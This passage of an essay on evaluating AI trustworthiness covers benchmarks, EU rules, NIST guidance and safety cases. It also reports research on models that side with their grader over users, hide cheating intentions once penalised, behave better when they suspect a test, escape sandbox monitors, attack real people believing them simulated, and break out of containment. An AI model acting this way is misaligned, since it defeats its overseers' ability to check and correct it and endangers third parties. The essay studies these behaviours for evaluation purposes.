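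2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks and users double ones, which makes no difference to how the code works. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies programming tasks and counted how often each used single quotation marks.

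If R is the rate of single quotation marks, the measure is:

gap = R(grader prefers single, users double) − R(grader prefers double, users single)

The gap is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with users. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how a model had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. Giving the two parties opposite preferences was also important because, in earlier trials that changed one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that the other parties shared it.

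Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions in all three pairings. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

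In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
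| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have broken more promises in the second condition than in the first, but the late version broke fewer. It also kept its promise more often than the early version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who tested both versions only in that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

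To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a chosen party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the copy trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. They also examined a copy that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tasks. On one measure of coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

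This is good evidence that training can shift what a model's behaviour follows, although it comes from a single training run. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main programming tests. The extra training might also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and a small gap could simply mean that the model failed to recall the documents. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not estimate how the released model behaves.

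### What a model writes about its reasons

Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler than retraining copies of it, but the reasoning does not always reveal why the model acts as it does. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the late version of o3 sometimes wrote that it would do what the grader wanted. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Some of those actions must therefore have come without any written reasoning about graders.

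Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it would. When the model was penalised in training for stating this intention, it did so less often but kept cheating without saying so. An evaluator who counted only the stated intentions would have overestimated the improvement.

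Penalising certain sentences makes them rarer, so the result does not show that the model had formed a plan to deceive anyone. If a hospital fined its staff for writing "second check skipped" in the notes, it would soon see fewer such entries, but it could not assume that staff were skipping fewer checks. An admission in a model's reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence about its aims than the absence of one.

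The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models also have less need to write their reasoning down. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

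### Awareness of being tested

B cannot tell a test scan from a patient's scan, but a language model may suspect that it is being tested. In 96 per cent of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion, just as a nurse may wonder whether a caller is an inspector and still treat every caller alike. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same whether or not one believes it is a test. Anthropic's review found high evaluation awareness in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared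 with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. A high score meant that signs inside the model linked this awareness to a choice it made. As cheema points out, Anthropic published little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, the 43 per cent is a reason to doubt the other results, but nobody can use it to correct them.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in 7 per cent when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect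 is real, a test that is labelled as one could make Fable 5.2 appear to cheat about a fifth as often as it does on the same task without the label.

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of alignment when a model can recognise the tests. As an invented example, suppose that a model cares only about its grader's approval, and behaves well in every test it recognises but badly in half of those it does not. An aligned model would behave well in all the tests, recognised or not.

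| Tests the model recognises | Tests in which it behaves badly | Chance that it passes 20 tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 1% |
| 96% | 2% | 67% |

Twenty good results multiply the odds that the model is aligned by about 87 (1 / 0.8²⁰) if the approval-seeking model would recognise 60 per cent of tests, but by only 1.5 (1 / 0.98²⁰) if it would recognise 96 per cent. A model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure, so AISI's figure does not measure how many tests a model would recognise. But the figure suggests that evaluators should not assume that models mistake tests for real work.

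Bad behaviour in a test is better evidence of a model's aims than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in one of AISI's hacking tests. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the researchers' simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, since a model that readily persuades itself that its targets aren't real could do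 the same outside a test.

Evaluators could instead watch what models do in real use, but this works only if monitors notice the bad behaviour. AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The researchers had told it to escape, so its successes are evidence about its abilities, not its aims. But they do mean that such a monitor would be less likely to catch a model that had a bad aim. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report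 on AISI's tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

### Whether a stable aim is only wider reliability

According to the collapse objection, A's aim matters only as reliability across more conditions. The objection succeeds for scan readers, because once someone has thought of the label, they can use a set of edited images to test whether a reader relies on it, without mentioning aims.

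The objection is less convincing for a system whose errors depend on whether anyone will notice them. Suppose two agents each close 1,000 records in the hospital's backlog, 10 of them wrongly. The first agent's errors are random. The second agent aims to close as many records as it can without being corrected, so it makes errors only in records that it expects nobody to reread. If the staff announce which 100 records they will reread, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the first agent's errors, but they will find none of the second agent's.

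The critic can reply that the hospital should treat the other 900 records as a separate condition, in which the second agent is right 98.9 per cent of the time instead of 100 per cent. This describes the difference correctly, but to measure it, the staff would have to reread records that the agent expects them not to check. Secret checks would work as long as the agent did not anticipate them. If it did, a larger sample would not give the staff the figure they wanted. They would need another kind of evidence about what guides the agent, such as an experiment that changes its beliefs about who is checking.

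The hospital wants reliability, including when nobody is looking, and an agent's aim is one of the grounds for expecting it. Aims differ from other grounds in how they interact with competence. Greater capability would probably reduce the first agent's errors, but it might only make the second agent better at predicting which records the staff will reread.

The aims a company deliberately builds into an AI system can also matter when they don't change the result. If the holiday assistant picks a hotel because the hotel paid, and that hotel is also the one the traveller would have liked best, the traveller has lost nothing. The traveller can still complain that the company hid a conflict of interest, as a client can complain about a financial adviser who takes secret commissions.

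### Whether talk of aims treats machines as persons

A program can have an aim, in the sense used here, without feeling or consciously wanting anything. This is a reply to critics of trust in AI who may object that only persons have aims, and that looking for them in a program repeats the mistake of looking for goodwill. The gap that Højmark and colleagues measured is a difference between two rates of behaviour, and it would be the same whether or not o3 wanted anything. Manzini and colleagues likewise define an assistant's agency as its ability to carry out a series of actions towards a user's goal without instructions for each one. They doubt that assistants have intentions, and hold that an assistant cannot truly betray anyone.

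Some arguments for extending trust to machines are weaker. Starke and colleagues follow Latour in treating even the Berlin key, a door key, as an agent. If a door key is an agent, then both readers and the scanners are too, so the term doesn't help us choose between them. Manzini and colleagues argue that trust can apply to AI because complex, autonomous systems leave their users uncertain about what they will do. But sailors are also uncertain about the weather, and this doesn't make the weather something to trust. We can test what a system follows without either argument.

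The word "aim" can still mislead by suggesting that a system pursues the same thing everywhere. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to both the model and the kind of task, since a model might try to satisfy the grader when programming but not in conversation. An evaluator who finds an aim in one setting has to test for it again in others.

The word also suggests more flexibility than B has. B follows the label, but it would do nothing to restore a label that someone had removed. The second backlog agent, however, might find another way to close records if the hospital blocked the usual one. An evaluator can test for this flexibility by blocking a system's usual route to a result and seeing whether it finds another. If the backlog agent does, blocking routes one at a time probably won't be enough, and the hospital may have to withdraw it.

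## What existing evaluations measure

Most hospitals have to depend on evaluations that others design, because few could retrain copies of a model to find out what guides its behaviour. These evaluations include benchmarks, official standards and the reports that developers publish with new models. Some developers have also begun to write arguments that a model is safe for a particular use.

### Benchmarks and consistency

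A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a system's score is usually the share it gets right. The score measures reliability at those tasks, but if evaluators count only one attempt at each, a system that succeeds by luck gets the same credit as one that would succeed every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark intended to measure consistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each family of four questions tests the same skill, but the questions differ in details such as names, wording or the layout of a picture. Eighteen language models each answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how likely a model was to get a single answer right, and how likely it was to get 16 answers all right,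 four for each question in a family.

If c of the six answers to a question were correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is:

P(all four correct) = c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

The figure for the family is the product of the results for its four questions. If a model gets one of its 24 answers to a family wrong, it is right 96 per cent of the time on single tries but has only a one in three chance of getting all 16 answers right.

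The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all 16 answers right averaged 86 per cent. Small differences between models on a single try became large over 16 answers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 over 16.

Comparing the two figures also shows whether a model's errors are scattered or concentrated. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right about 70 per cent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so 92.4 per cent of the time, because it kept failing the same few questions and almost never failed the rest. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.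 Users can catch some of the occasional errors by asking again and comparing the answers, but not errors that a model repeats.

All this improves the measurement of reliability without adding another notion, because answering a question correctly every time, whatever its wording, is only a stricter task. The results also depend heavily on the conditions. Gemini 4 Carbon's figure for 16 answers was 63.1 per cent when it reasoned little before answering and 80.5 per cent when it reasoned more. How to treat refusals is also a decision about the task. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's figure from 67.4 per cent to 63.0.

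A benchmark that requires a model to pass every variant measures reliability over nearby cases, and only over the ones that the evaluators chose. Pritchard might object that it tests for safety in Pritchard's sense and not only for a high success rate, because a model that passes every variant could not easily have failed. But scan reader B, which follows the scanner's label, would be right about all four versions of a ward patient's scan if they all showed a tumour and carried the ward's label. It would fail if one version had a different label, but the hospital would then have found the fault because it thought to vary the label, not because it required consistent answers.

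The benchmark could also have tested stated uncertainty. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39 per cent of the questions they failed, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. But the researchers did not label correct answers in the same way, so these figures don't show whether the models hedge more when they are wrong. If a model hedged on 39 per cent of its correct answers too, its hedging would be no more useful as a warning than B's flags.

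Kelly and colleagues come closest to another notion when they analyse the causes of wrong answers, which a hospital cannot learn from the score alone. About 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. In another 8 per cent, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Answering the familiar puzzle suggests that the model is relying on the puzzle's resemblance to something in its training data, much as B follows the label. The classification is approximate because an AI model did it, though a second model agreed in 84 per cent of cases.

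Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it at least once, and kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. This selection makes the benchmark good for comparing models, but poor for predicting how often a model will make mistakes in ordinary use.

Researchers also call a test score reliable if repeating the test gives the same score. This kind of reliability is a property of the test, not the system. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 79 per cent of single test runs gave the same verdict in all three repetitions, but averaging over the repetitions removed most of the noise. A hospital could repeat its test of B until it knew B's accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point and still know nothing about the label.

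### The European guidelines

The expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI had 52 members, and at least one disliked the name. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Caltagirone and colleagues quote, wrote that "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". The guidelines list seven requirements, most of which concern both a system and the people answerable for it:

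| Requirement | What it asks about the system | What it asks about people |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can staff understand and overrule its answers? | Does anyone have the time and authority to do so? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Is it accurate, and does it withstand attacks and changed conditions? | Do they have a plan for failures? |
| Privacy and data governance | Does it reveal personal data? | Who may collect and see the data? |
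| Transparency | Can it explain its answers? | Do they document it and tell people that they are dealing with AI? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does it work equally well for different groups? | Whom did they consult about the design? |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | How much energy does it use? | Should they be using it at all? |
| Accountability | Does it keep records that an auditor can check? | Who answers for harm, and how can people get redress? |

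Robustness is mostly reliability under a wider range of conditions. Transparency can supply known grounds, and oversight concerns how much discretion a system has. Fairness covers error rates for each group and, read generously, whether a system responds to the right facts. Accountability matters for normative expectations because someone has to answer complaints. None of these requirements directly concerns a system's aims.

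Each requirement needs two separate answers, because a good result in one column of the table can hide a bad one in the other. For example, a company might have an excellent complaints procedure but a scan reader that often makes mistakes. The list of requirements is also the same for every kind of system, although Simion and Kelp argue that it should vary with a system's function.

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, object that the guidelines provide no way to quantify trustworthiness. The expert group turned its requirements into checklists in 2020, but organisations use these to assess themselves, so the answers are subjective. Technical tools produce numbers, but only for particular aspects of trustworthiness. Papademas and colleagues propose combining the checklists with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by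 the links between them. They would treat the requirements and their components as a network and calculate a level of trustworthiness for each.

This might make assessments more consistent, but some of the requirements don't need a number. The hospital can use an error rate, but if A misses a patient's tumour, she needs to know who will be held accountable for the mistake, and she can't learn that from an accountability score of 0.8.

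### The AI Act and acceptable risk

Unlike the expert group's guidelines, the EU's AI Act is binding. *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. Parts already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028.

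The amendment to the EU AI Act mainly changed the compliance dates. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. The duties to manage risks, govern data and provide for human oversight are the same. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only gave itself more time.

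Some of the duties for high-risk systems concern the system itself, which has to be accurate, robust and secure, keep logs, and be designed so that people can oversee it. Other duties fall on the provider, which has to document the system and correct faults that emerge after the sale, and on the organisation that uses the system, which has to assign competent people to oversee it. A screen that displays the patient's previous scan beside the new one would help meet the design requirement, but only the hospital can make sure that a radiologist has time to look at it.

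Duties under the Act also depend on how much a system decides. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from most of these duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment that a person makes. This exemption is close to Nickel's idea of discretionary authority, and it fails in the same way if the person approves whatever the system prepares.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2024 that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. In their view, the EU treats an AI system as trustworthy once experts have judged its risks acceptable, and expects citizens to trust it for that reason. They also suspect, in a passage Caltagirone and colleagues quote, that the EU emphasizes trustworthiness strategically, to get people to use AI more and so release its economic and social potential.

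Accepting a risk is different from trusting someone. Baier's customers accept a risk when they buy food in a shop where someone has poisoned items on the shelves, but they don't trust anyone there. A risk can also be acceptable because the benefits are large, however careless the company is. A and B make the same errors equally often on the test scans, so an official who judged their risks from that test would have to accept both or neither.

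However, the criticism applies more to the Act's language than to its contents. Unlike a judgement that a risk is acceptable, the duties to document, oversee and correct a system give the hospital someone to complain to when something goes wrong, because a named company or hospital can fail to carry them out. These duties provide part of what normative expectations require, even if "trustworthy" is the wrong word for the result.

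### Frameworks for organisations

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the rest, and uses the usual engineering definition of reliability.

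Most of these characteristics belong to the system, but accountability belongs to people. NIST pairs it with transparency, although a system can be transparent even if nobody is accountable for it. NIST also warns that a system's trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. This is better than averaging them, which would let good security offset unfairness.

In the rest of the framework, NIST advises organisations to decide who is responsible for risks ("govern"), work out where and how a system will operate ("map"), test it ("measure") and act on the results ("manage"). NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so two hospitals could follow the framework equally well and reach opposite decisions about A.

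ISO 42001, an international standard that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites as an influence, also sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. If A's maker follows such a standard, the hospital has some evidence that the maker is competent and careful. This makes it more likely that somebody has tested A on children's scans, but the hospital still needs the results of that test.

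### System cards

Developers publish a system card with many new models. It reports the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. A card usually covers several kinds of evaluation, which test different notions.

Many of the tests measure what a model can do, including harmful things. For example, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, November 2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. Such ratings depend on how well a model performs dangerous tasks, so they too concern reliability, but a high rating is a reason to strengthen safeguards rather than to rely on the model more. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first in Humanity's First Exam. Both results indicate that the model is very capable, but not whether it would use its hacking skills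 against the people it works for.

Cards often include alignment tests too. A developer might give a model a chance to cheat or deceive someone, and record what it does. These tests come closer to measuring a model's aims than any benchmark score does, but good results are weaker evidence when the model may detect that it is being tested.

A card is also a public statement by a company, but it may contain few commitments. Most of it reports past results, like B's score of 950. A developer would make a commitment if it promised, for example, to keep a safeguard in place for as long as the model was on sale. The developer also chooses which tests to run and publish, so what Durán and Pozzi call the tyranny of the few is a danger here too.

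### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given use. Engineers write them for other dangerous technologies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for AI safety cases. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a series of safety reviews that models and their safeguards have to pass before employees can use the models and again before release.

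Suppose the hospital wants A to clear unflagged scans with no radiologist looking at them. Its safety case might run as follows:

1. In the hospital's test, A was wrong on about 1.1 per cent of unflagged scans.
2. Next year's scans will be like the ones in the test.
3. Radiologists will reread every scan that A flags.
4. Each month they will also reread 100 unflagged scans, chosen at random, and will stop using A in this way if they find more than two errors.
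5. An error rate of up to 2 per cent is no worse than the radiologists achieve on such scans.
6. So using A in this way is at least as safe as the present arrangement.

The test score supports only the first step of the argument. The other steps set out what else must be true before the score can justify anything, and critics can challenge each step separately. For example, if A's error rate rose to 4 per cent, a sample of 100 scans would still contain two errors or fewer about 23 per cent of the time. The hospital could reduce the chance of missing such a rise to about 4 per cent if it reread 300 scans and stopped using A when it found more than six errors. Nobody could have found or fixed this weakness from A's score alone.

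If the hospital planned to swap its scanners, the same argument for B would fail at the second step, because B's maker has no evidence that B would work afterwards and the score of 950 doesn't provide any. A safety case therefore mainly supplies known grounds for reliability. It also limits a system's discretion, because the argument covers one use and the hospital would need another argument before letting A clear children's scans. The third and fourth steps assign work to the radiologists, so the hospital knows whom to ask if nobody does it.

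An argument also shows more than a score when something goes wrong. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI trains its research models in isolated environments without live internet access, uses monitors to watch all their activity, and tests the barriers by having teams of its models try to escape. In September 2026 the monitors detected a research model that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The incident would have lowered a single score for containment without showing OpenAI which part needed repair, whereas in an argument it counts against the step about barriers and supports the step about monitors.

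A convincing argument can be weaker than it looks. If the hospital were 95 per cent confident of each of its five premises, and the premises were independent, it should be only about 77 per cent confident that all five were true. The people who write a safety case also usually want its conclusion to be true. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

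Outsiders with access to the evidence can challenge such assumptions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. These groups could find evidence about a model's aims, or about whether OpenAI keeps its commitments, that the public could not get from using ChatGPT. A court may also examine some of this evidence, since California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments and is seeking an order requiring safeguards.

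### The two scan readers under each evaluation

Suppose A and B differ in four of the ways described so far. A responds to tumours, while B responds to the label. A's flags pick out most of its errors, while B's flags are no better than random. A's maker has published tests on other scanners and promised no more than 60 errors per 1,000 scans. B's maker has published only B's score. The table assumes that each evaluator works honestly but has no special reason to suspect the label.

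| Form of evaluation | Differences it would reveal | Differences it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 1,000 test scans | None, since both readers score 950 | All four |
| Repeated readings and altered copies of scans | B's use of the label, if an altered copy happens to change it | The flags, unless someone compares them with the errors; the published tests; the promise |
| The EU expert group's checklist | A's published tests; who answers for each reader's errors | The label and the flags, unless the maker filling in the checklist knows about them |
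| The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Gaps in the documentation of B's accuracy and limits | The label, if all the test scans carry it; promises that go beyond the law |
| NIST's framework | Whether each maker has a procedure for testing on new scanners | Any fault that the maker's chosen tests don't cover |
| A system card from each maker | A's tests on other scanners; how well the flags work, if the makers report it | The label, if B's maker never looked for it; the promise, unless A's maker repeats it in the card |
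| A safety case for use in this hospital | The lack of evidence that B would work after a change of scanner; whether the flags are good enough to decide which scans to reread | The label itself, if nobody challenges the premise that next year's scans will be like the test scans |
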